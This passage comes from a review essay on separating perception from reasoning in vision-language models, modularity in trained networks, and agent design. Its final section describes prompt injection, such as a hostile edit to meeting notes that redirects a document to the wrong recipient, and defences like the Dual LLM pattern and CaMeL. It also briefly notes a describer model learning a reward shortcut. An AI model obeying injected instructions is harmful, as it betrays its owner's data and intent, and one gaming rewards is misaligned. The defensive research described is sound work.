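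After training, however, the describer by design sends a tentative solution along with its caption, because the two together work better. The reasoner still can't see the image, but it does see the describer's answer. If both give the same wrong answer, a correct caption no longer proves that the error came from the reasoner, which may have adopted the describer's answer.

### Pointing instead of describing

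The first stage can produce coordinates instead of sentences. *SPARC* (Avogaro, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) runs the same vision-language model twice. In the first run, the model receives the image and the question and outputs the coordinates of the relevant parts of the image. In the second, it receives the image again, with sharp close-ups of those parts, and answers the question.

They compare the two runs to the brain's visual pathways and its prefrontal cortex, much as Mokaria and colleagues did with software agents. The case for the design rests on its results, though, not on the comparison. On three sets of questions about small details in large photographs, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters did as follows:

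| Method | Full-size image | Image reduced to 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 72.6% | 41.7% |
| Zoom in repeatedly while reasoning | 73.1% | 36.8% |
| SPARC | 74.8% | 51.0% |

SPARC cuts its close-ups from the original photograph, which helps explain its large lead on reduced images. But with the 8-billion-parameter version and 512-pixel images, repeated zooming scored higher than SPARC, 56.5% to 54.8%.

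The split also lets the model repeat only the perception. This takes little compute because a set of coordinates is very short, so the model can search the image eight times and merge overlapping boxes before it starts to reason. Doing so raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on full-size images from 74.8% to 82.0%, while the average number of close-ups rose only from 1.64 to 1.88.

Avogaro and colleagues also trained a small set of extra weights to find relevant regions. These weights are active in the first run and off in the second, so training them can't damage the model's reasoning. The method requires a model that can output coordinates or a separate object detector.

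Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive-to-Reason*, train one model in the same two roles. They first measured how much the choice of region matters. On V-Star, one of the three question sets that Avogaro and colleagues used, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 81.7% by itself and 90.6% with the correct regions marked and enlarged, which removed almost half of its errors.

Training alternates between the perceiver and the reasoner. In one phase, the model learns to choose image regions that lead a fixed copy of the reasoner to the right answer. In the other, it learns to answer from regions that a fixed copy of the perceiver chooses. Nobody has to mark the correct regions in the training images. But both roles use the same weights, so training one can also affect the other.

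The trained model scored 93.2% on V-Star, more than the original model scored when given the regions marked as correct. So besides any improvement in finding those regions, the training must have improved the answering or taught the model to choose regions that are more useful than the marked ones. More useful regions are possible because, as Avogaro and colleagues point out, the best close-up sometimes includes an object's surroundings.

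### How many errors are perception errors?

Researchers can also estimate what share of a model's errors come from perception by reading what it wrote before each wrong answer. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this for Qwen3-VL-8B on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Haiku attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to visual perception. They concluded that longer reasoning can't make up for a misread image, since a model that rechecks its steps tends to repeat the misreading.

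The judge may have made mistakes, especially if it misread the same diagrams. The written steps also don't show whether the model failed to detect a detail or detected it and didn't use it. Most importantly, a solution can contain two errors. If a model misreads an angle and would also have chosen the wrong theorem, the answer would still be wrong after correcting the angle.

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models often failed abstract puzzles because they misread the pictures. The puzzles follow the style of ARC, a well-known test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The researchers had a model describe each picture separately, so that no description could contain a pattern found by comparing pictures. The model then used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle.

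GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, which uses small coloured grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver has to find what a set of line drawings has in common. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o achieved alone.

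The researchers also read through samples of the models' solutions and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Puzzles | Perception errors, without → with descriptions | Reasoning errors, without → with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50 puzzles) | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100 puzzles) | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE (50 puzzles) | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |

On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the model solved only 7 more puzzles because reasoning errors rose by 8. Misreadings had probably hidden many of those reasoning errors before. The share of failures that begin with a misreading can therefore be much larger than the share that better perception would prevent, and the same caution applies to the 86.9% figure.

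Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception, which is probably too strong. Writing the descriptions also gives a model more steps to work on the puzzle, and it was told to look for the kinds of features that people notice. Both models were fairly old by the end of 2025, so the results don't show how often current models misread such puzzles. Still, the reasoner stayed the same, so the jump from 34.5% to 82.5% is hard to explain without a large perception problem in LLaVA-1.5.

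### Separate lessons and separate rewards

If perception is the weaker ability, training can target it without splitting the model. Wu and colleagues train a single model first on perception, then on reasoning with text, and finally on reasoning about images. For the first stage, they generate questions from detailed captions and keep only those the model answers correctly from the caption but wrongly from the image.

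Training in stages gave 1.5% higher accuracy on visual mathematics and 20.8% shorter reasoning than mixing all the data together. The order of the stages mattered more, as teaching reasoning before perception lowered a Qwen2.5 model's visual mathematics score from 42.3% to 37.7%. Training on reasoning alone improved mathematics but reduced the MMStar score by 1.6%. These results are better evidence for the importance of perception than the judge's labels, because Wu and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. But a 1.5% gain is far smaller than one might expect from addressing a cause that supposedly accounts for 86.9% of the errors.

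Ordinary reinforcement learning has a related problem, because when a model sees correctly but reasons badly, it penalises everything the model wrote, including the correct observations. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model put its observations and its reasoning in separately labelled blocks, alternating between them as often as it needs. A text-only "blindfolded" reasoner then receives the observations and the question, without the image. If the reasoner answers correctly, the observations earn their own reward.

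When the model's own answer is wrong but its observations pass this test, the method reduces the penalty on the observations. If A is the negative advantage of the whole response, the observations get

A + α|A|,

where α sets the strength of the protection. With A = −0.5 and α = 0.8, they get −0.1, while the faulty reasoning isn't protected in this way.

The blindfolded test has weaknesses, some of which Wang, Xu and colleagues discuss. Some images, such as mazes, are hard to put into words. The text-only reasoner can also fail on a good description, so the model misses a reward it should have received. An observation that states the right answer could also pass, and models can learn this shortcut, as Gou's describer did. Wang, Xu and colleagues limit the length of the observations, but an answer can be short enough to fit within the limit.

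### What the describer didn't know would matter

Suppose a photograph shows a man on a railway platform, and someone asks whether he will catch the 9:40 train. A general description might mention his hat and suitcase but leave out the station clock. The reasoner then cannot determine the time.

Tailoring the describer's instruction to the question reduces this problem. Qiao and colleagues compared a general instruction with a version that the reasoner had extended to suit the question. The extended instruction raised GPT-4o's score as a describer from 48.4% to 54.5% and LLaVA-1.5's from 34.3% to 38.1%. It didn't help on every type of question, partly because some models had trouble following the longer instruction. Gou and colleagues found that general captions worked better than question-specific ones before they trained the describer, and worse afterward.

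A single round of guidance may still not be enough. The describer might report that the clock shows 9:35 and the departure board lists the 9:40 on platform 4. Which platform the man is standing on becomes relevant only after that report, and the reasoner can't look at the image to check. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that people constantly return to what they see to test and revise their ideas, so their model can alternate between observing and reasoning.

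Avogaro and colleagues found that repeated zooming produces long, disorganised contexts that small models handle badly, and that it sometimes did worse than answering directly. But they acknowledge that V-Star mainly tests whether a model can find a small object, and that the question is easy to answer once it has. Such questions rarely need a second look, so they are a poor test of whether committing early to certain regions does harm. Avogaro and colleagues also report tests in which SPARC had no trouble with questions about the whole scene, and they suggest repeated zooming within their two-stage design as future work.

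Delay is a more practical objection. A reasoner that needs the full description can't start until the describer has finished. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token description takes eight seconds, while a 20-token box takes 0.4 seconds. SPARC also saves time by reusing the first run's processing of the image in the second.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy*, object to both the delay and the loss of information, and they drop the separate stages. At each reasoning step, they compare the model's average attention per image token with its average attention per text token. When the ratio of image to text attention is high, they treat the step as perception, and the model passes on a mixture of word vectors weighted by probability instead of choosing a word. If it gives "red" a probability of 60% and "orange" 40%, the mixture keeps both possibilities. When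 the ratio falls, the model returns to writing words. Kang and colleagues report that this is faster and more accurate than writing out every step.

The papers all describe their methods as separating or decoupling perception and reasoning, but they mean quite different things by it:

| Design | Separate weights | Separate training | Readable interface | Reasoner gets only the interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
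| Qiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Text | Yes |
| Gou and colleagues | Yes | No, the describer learns from the reasoner's success | Text with a tentative solution | Yes |
| Avogaro and colleagues | Only the optional additional weights | Optional | Boxes | No |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | No | Alternating phases | Boxes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Successive stages | None | No |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | No | No, but separate rewards | Labelled text | No |
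| Kang and colleagues | No | No | None for perceptual steps | No |

A describer that receives the question is also no longer encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because the system's goal influences what it reports. Goals seem to influence human vision somewhat too, as when people search a film for vehicles. Even without encapsulation, engineers can still replace the reasoner or read the description.

Giving the reasoner the image again makes its answers harder to check. A user of SPARC can see which regions the model enlarged, but the answer may depend on something elsewhere in the image. A text-only reasoner learns about the image only from the description, which a person can compare with the image.

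## Does separation appear by itself inside trained networks?

Two-stage systems have separate describers and reasoners because engineers built them that way. End-to-end training doesn't impose this separation, but some parts of a network may still come to specialize in perception and others in reasoning. If networks do this by themselves, the division has a basis in the problem, and engineers have a reason to build it in beyond imitating a view of how the brain works. Researchers have looked for such divisions in small simulated circuits and, more recently, in language and multimodal models with billions of connections.

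### Dense wiring and separate failures

A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between the groups. It is functionally modular if removing a part harms one ability but not the others. A network can have either property without the other. Two densely wired groups with few connections between them might both take part in every task, and a network in which every unit connects to every other might still use some units for only one task.

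Removing one part doesn't prove much, because the lost ability may just be the more fragile one. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, the pattern seen between D.F. and the patients with optic ataxia. In a network, removing part A might ruin arithmetic but spare spelling, while removing part B does the reverse.

The usual measure of structural modularity is called Q. Divide a network into groups, and let L be the total number of connections. For each group s, let l_s be the number of connections inside it and d_s the number of connection ends attached to its units. Then

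Q = Σ [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ],

summed over the groups. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if every unit kept its number of connections but had random partners.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are six units and seven connections. Each triangle contains three connections, and its units have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 connection ends, so each triangle contributes

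3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.429 − 0.250 = 0.179,

and Q is about 0.36. Other groupings of the same network score lower. Putting all six units in one group gives 0, and splitting off the two corners of one triangle that don't touch the joining edge gives about 0.12. The modularity of a network is the highest Q that any grouping reaches.

### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005) used simulated evolution to find out when such groups arise. They started with random circuits of logic gates. In each generation, they kept the circuits that came closest to computing a target formula and copied them with random changes. One target was (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The formula has obvious parts, but the evolved circuits had tangled wiring.

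Kashtan and Alon then switched the target every few generations between this formula and the same one with OR in the middle. This time modular circuits evolved, with a separate group of gates for each XOR. These circuits could adapt to each switch by changing only the piece that combines the two results. Modular circuits did not evolve when the targets changed without keeping the same parts.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular networks without changing the goal. Their networks received eight pixels and had to decide whether the left and right halves both contained an object. Selection for correct answers alone produced non-modular networks. When selection also favoured fewer connections, modular networks evolved, and these adapted faster to new tasks. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015)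 found the same for hierarchy, in which modules are nested within larger modules. Without selection for fewer connections, no hierarchy evolved even when the task was hierarchical.

A problem that divides neatly into parts is therefore not enough to make a network divide into separate parts. In these simulations, something else had to make tangled solutions worse, either a goal that kept changing or a penalty on connections. Ordinary training usually has a fixed goal and no explicit penalty for each connection, so whether it produces separation is an open question.

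### Clusters in trained networks

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for structural modules in networks that classify images. Because connections in these networks differ in strength, the researchers used the normalised cut, a measure related to Q. For each group, they divided the strength of the connections leaving the group by the total of its units' connection strengths, then added up the results. Lower scores mean cleaner separation. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

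Trained networks were often more clusterable than networks with random starting weights. But training also changes how many weights are large and how many are small, which could affect the score without any real grouping. To control for this, an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pruned 90% of the weights from each trained network, divided what remained into four groups, and compared the result with 320 copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Many networks were more clusterable than all their copies, which would happen by chance about once in 321 times. But five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were less clusterable than all their copies, which is equally unlikely to happen by chance.

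Even the networks that passed the test were "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms. A cluster in the wiring doesn't necessarily have its own function, so these results can't show whether different parts of the networks perform different functions.

### Specialised parts that nobody reuses

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues tested directly whether parts of a network have separate functions. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each weight w a switch b of 0 or 1, so the network computes with w × b. They then trained only the switches on one subtask, with pressure to turn off every weight it didn't need. The weights left on form the subtask's module. Inverting all the switches checks the result by removing the module. The network should then fail that subtask but still perform the others.

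Networks often specialised, for instance by using different weights for addition and multiplication. But when a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, it learned addition twice, with mostly different weights for each pair. By contrast, a module designed by an engineer, such as the one for "red" in the networks of Andreas and colleagues, is reused for every question that needs it. If training builds a new copy of an operation everywhere the operation is needed, a network can be full of specialised parts and still handle new combinations badly.

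Dobs and colleagues (2022) found a cleaner split in vision. They trained a single network to recognise faces and classify objects, without assigning filters to either task. Removing the filters that mattered most for either task mainly damaged performance on that task. The early layers served both tasks, and the split developed in later layers. Networks trained on only one of the tasks did badly at the other, which suggests that faces and objects require different features and explains why the network shared less in its later layers. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

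Like L.M.'s motion blindness, however, this split lies within perception and says nothing about a border with reasoning.

Even when designers give a network modules and leave training to determine what each is for, the modules don't necessarily learn separate skills. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal et al., 2022) tested such networks on artificial data generated by known rules, which made it possible to check whether each module had learned one rule. Modules helped most when the researchers told the network which module to use for each input. Networks that had to learn this themselves often didn't get the full benefit. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) describes two problems with such networks, collapse, where the network uses only a few of its modules, and poor specialisation.

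### Grammar, arithmetic and other people's feelings

Neuroscientists find the brain areas that process language by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models, selected the units that responded much more strongly to sentences, and switched them off. This severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off random units did not. The researchers also used similar contrasts for logical reasoning and for reasoning about other people, and found specialised units in some models but not in others.

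*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits that models use for different tasks. Circuits for grammar and word forms overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and recalling facts, but they overlapped little with each other as well. That doesn't match the standard account of the human language network, in which the same regions respond to grammar and to word meaning. (The account is itself somewhat controversial.)

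Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much more order. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they computed

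score = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

where a and a′ are the neuron's activity on the two questions, and m is the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron scores high if it responds differently to the two questions and the answer depends on it.

They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. To test whether the neurons really mattered, they gave them the activity that belonged to the other question of the pair and measured how much accuracy fell:

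| Neurons changed | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about physical objects | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Changing the language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the models' reasoning mostly unchanged. The models still wrote well-formed sentences after changes to the neurons for physical reasoning, but drew wrong conclusions.

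Only language neurons were common in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the models first parse the text and then pass the resulting description to systems that reason about it. Of all the findings about language models, this comes closest to a spontaneous split between perception and reasoning. But language neurons also appear alongside reasoning neurons in the middle and late layers, so the layout only partly reflects this order of processing.

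The scoring method probably makes the models look more divided than they are. A neuron that detects the plus sign is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it scores zero, even though the model might fail at every sum without it. The method misses any neuron that responds the same way to both questions, and neurons shared across domains are the most likely to be missed. The 3.0% overlap between domains is also well above chance. If overlap means the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either, two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, roughly a sixtieth of the reported figure.

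### A small vocabulary that many circuits use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for shared machinery instead. They asked whether Claude has something that works similarly to the workspace in global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. In that theory, many specialised processes run in the brain unnoticed, and information becomes conscious when it enters a common workspace that all of them can use. The researchers took no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

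They looked for internal states that the model could put into words. Let h be the vector that represents the model's state at some layer, and h_final the vector at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. They computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions in a thousand texts. J shows how a small change at the earlier layer typically affects what the model says now or later. With its help they could assign a direction in h to each word in the vocabulary. Typically about 25 of these directions were noticeably active at a time, and they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's state.

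Changing these directions changed the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the answer that matched the new direction 70% of the time in two models and 54% in a smaller one.

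Other tasks went on as if nothing had happened. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and exchanged the direction for the passage's language with another one:

| Task with a Spanish passage | After exchanging "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in this language | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
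| Continue the passage | The model goes on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | It still notices an inserted French sentence |

The direction for "Spanish" was active in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. Suppressing the ten strongest word directions at every position made questions that required an unspoken intermediate step nearly impossible for the model, but it could still judge the mood of a text or find an answer stated in it. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

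The workspace seems to begin about a third of the way through the layers. To test this without relying on J, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries. In the early layers, the model's state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through, it represented one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Graded input therefore becomes a definite category partway through the network, much as it does in the object list of a driving system.

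This looks like a readable interface that nobody designed, but information can bypass it. Continuing a Spanish passage requires information about its language, which reaches the output by some other route. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the model has no obviously separable input processors, and that they have no evidence of encapsulated modules outside the workspace.

Part of the result follows from the method, since a search for states that correspond to single words will find words and miss thoughts that take several words to express. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the workspace, but that would make the claim that "automatic" tasks bypass the workspace true by definition. Block faces the same danger when he excludes imagery from perception. The exchange experiments don't depend on that label, and they are strong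 evidence that the same information can take different routes depending on how the model has to use it.

### Removing the visual direction

A model that learned from images may also use what it learned there when it reads plain text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this in ten multimodal models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text and for images, and took the direction between the two averages:

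v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖.

Then they gave the model tasks without any images and removed this direction from its internal state h, wholly or in part:

h ← h − α(h · v)v, where α = 1 removes it completely.

In Chameleon with 7 billion parameters, doing this at one early layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following written directions and raised it by 5.6 points on expressions such as "not true and false". Doing the same with random directions had no comparable effect.

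The size of that drop is hard to interpret because Chameleon initially got only about 41% of the yes-or-no navigation questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the change may reflect the model's bias toward certain answers. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. On four-option questions about what someone would see from another position, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on a hard one. It still gave complete answers, but its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

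The direction also matters for tasks that aren't spatial. When it was removed from the same model, accuracy at tracking an object's colour through twelve repaintings fell from 96% to 44%. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, removing it reduced accuracy at recalling colours and materials from a description from 100% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the models' thinking as "vision-shaped" and don't claim that the models form pictures.

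Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on images had created this dependence. When they removed a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen2.5-7B, a related model trained only on text, scores on spatial tasks fell 18.5 points more than scores on the controls. The model had evidently learned part of the dependence from text. Removing the direction from Chameleon in LLaMA-7B had almost no effect, and they conclude that image training introduced the dependence in Chameleon. This conclusion is weaker because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch. Separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so a direction that matters in one can be meaningless in another.

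Zhang and colleagues had to revise one of their conclusions. In the 30-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, they found no selective effect with seven methods based on the difference between text and images, but they did find one with a direction based on the difference between the navigation task and the logic task. They inferred that the larger model still had a mechanism for spatial reasoning but had separated it from vision, and they thought its greater size had made this possible.

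But none of the seven methods had used real images in the way the model normally receives them. When Zhang and colleagues ran 50 photographs through Chameleon's own image tokeniser, together with text, they obtained a different direction. Removing it from the middle layers lowered the navigation score from 57.6% to 24.0% but barely changed the logic score, which went from 55.6% to 55.2%. The earlier methods had found an apparent separation because they measured the wrong direction. The larger model still linked vision to spatial reasoning, but in deeper layers.

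### Task, data, architecture or measurement

Han and colleagues argue that the task itself produces the divisions they found. Brains have to save energy, partly by using few neurons at a time, but nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. If brains and language models still divide their work alike, saving energy can't be the only reason. GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that can't solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 also represents what the words mean, this suggests that the finer divisions come from solving the problems rather than from representing the words' meanings.

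In the simulated circuits, the task alone was not enough to produce separation. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding, because they measured function and Clune and colleagues measured wiring. Training a large model may also penalize connections indirectly. Engineers commonly add weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do little to improve the model's performance. Nobody has shown that this causes the divisions in language models, but it is a possible explanation besides the task, even though these models have no need to save energy.

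The training data may also explain the divisions. Language models learn from text that people wrote, in which arithmetic, gossip and descriptions of physical events mostly occur in different places and use different words. The models therefore don't develop separately from people in the way that wings evolved separately in birds and bats, which is the comparison Han and colleagues use to argue that the divisions are useful. Han and colleagues still found the divisions after controlling for similarity in meaning between the prompts, but that control can't remove the influence of human thinking on the training text. The six models also learned from broadly similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

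Architecture appears to influence where in a network a function develops more than whether it develops. In Zhang's experiments, removing the visual direction did the most harm in the early layers of models that take in images at the start, such as Chameleon and Qwen3-VL. It did the most harm in the late layers of Liquid, which its developers made by training an existing text model on images, and of two models that generate images by a separate route.

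The answer may depend most on what researchers choose to measure. Han and colleagues selected tasks that neuroscientists already assign to one of four brain networks, which made a grouping into those networks among the easiest patterns to find. A task that needs both physical and social reasoning, such as guessing why someone is carrying an umbrella indoors, would have been a harder test. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that the brain model developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux "inspired much of our work". *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's report was still changing while the two researchers discussed it with the company, partly because of their questions. This is legitimate, and the experiments could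 have failed. But researchers in both cases found the kind of structure they were looking for, and the models may contain both a shared channel and specialised neurons.

None of these experiments compares perception tasks with reasoning tasks inside one multimodal model. The closest evidence is Zhang's, which suggests that perception and reasoning are entangled, because a direction defined by the difference between text and images also supports reasoning about scenes the model has only read about.

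## Software agents that keep reading apart from planning

Mixing perception and reasoning need not harm an end-to-end network's answers, but it becomes dangerous in a software agent, a language model that can also act, for instance by sending e-mail or moving files. Here perception means reading text from outside, such as messages and web pages, and reasoning means choosing what to do. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger writes an instruction into a message, and the agent may follow it as if it came from its owner.

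The agent is vulnerable because the model receives the owner's request and the outside text as one sequence of tokens. The security researcher Ariel Fogel says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that no mechanism reliably separates the two inside the model, so some engineers try to separate them outside the model.

### Two models and a controller

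The software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the assistant into two models. In Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the system works as follows:

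1. The privileged model asks for the e-mail. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

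The privileged model handles only the names, so nothing in the e-mail can give it instructions. As an exception, Willison lets the quarantined model pass on a category from a fixed list, once the controller has checked that the category is on the list. A hostile e-mail can then cause the quarantined model to choose the wrong category, but the e-mail's text still can't reach the privileged model.

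Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake in the controller could let outside text through.

### Sending Bob a document

He had also missed a flaw. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. Anyone who can edit the notes can put in a different address, and the correct plan will then send the document to the wrong person.

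Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and presented CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that also tracks data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values it calculated from which others. For Bob's document, the program has five steps:

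| Step | Result | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | notes | Outside text |
| Quarantined model extracts the document's name | name | notes |
| Quarantined model extracts Bob's address | address | notes |
| Fetch the document with this name | document | name, and so notes |
| Send the document | An e-mail | document and address |

Each value carries labels, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes policies as Python functions that receive a requested action, its arguments and their labels, and either allow or deny the action. Before the last step, a policy could check whether the user already trusts the address. If so, the system sends the e-mail; otherwise, it can ask the user first.

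### What the notes can still change

Let u be the user's request, d the descriptions of the available tools, and x the outside text. An ordinary agent chooses each action from all three. In CaMeL, the program is

p = P(u, d),

where P is the privileged model. Since x is not among its inputs, the notes cannot add a step to the program or remove one. This is Fodor's encapsulation in reverse, since here the planner is shielded from what the system perceives. The guarantee assumes that u and d are trustworthy, so it fails if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

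But the program runs on values that the quarantined model extracts from outside text, and these may be false. If the notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, a policy that checks only the recipient will let the program send it. Outside text can also affect which branch of a program runs. A program that replies to urgent messages and files the others will reply to any message that the quarantined model mistakes for urgent.

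Protection against false values depends on the policies, which someone has to write and maintain. Willison is nervous about leaving this to users, because people who are repeatedly asked for approval learn to click "yes" to everything.

The program exists before any outside text arrives, so other software can check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite set of states and test every path through them against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. If the check fails, the privileged model gets an example of the violation and can repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

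### The price in unfinished tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. They then repeat tasks with hostile instructions planted in the text that the agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

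| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| A second model that cleans the text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

They took CaMeL's figures from its developers' published results because they couldn't fully reproduce them, so the gap of 29 points is approximate. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which often carried out the attacker's task instead. CaMeL's developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, report that it uses a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

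Other teams' results vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and again found no successful attacks, in 629 attempts, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adapter may have caused some of the failures.

Both the separation and the policies can prevent an agent from completing a task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the separation alone by running CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialists. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

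One reason for the loss is that the planner must write code to process results it has never seen. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out its format. For CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. Engineers need to do this work only once for each set of tools.

### When the text has to decide

Separating reading from planning is harder when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to do whatever a landlord's letter requires. A planner cannot write the exact program without knowing what the letter says, but if the letter's contents can trigger any action, the system loses the guarantee that the separation provides.

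Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 such cases among AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They built 60 tasks that each require a change of plan partway through and contain at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. In tests with GPT-4o, agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. This is a fair test of the design's weak point, though a stronger planner might anticipate more of the changes.

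*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a split between planning and perception for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a program with a branch for every situation it predicts, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. A vision-language model then reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

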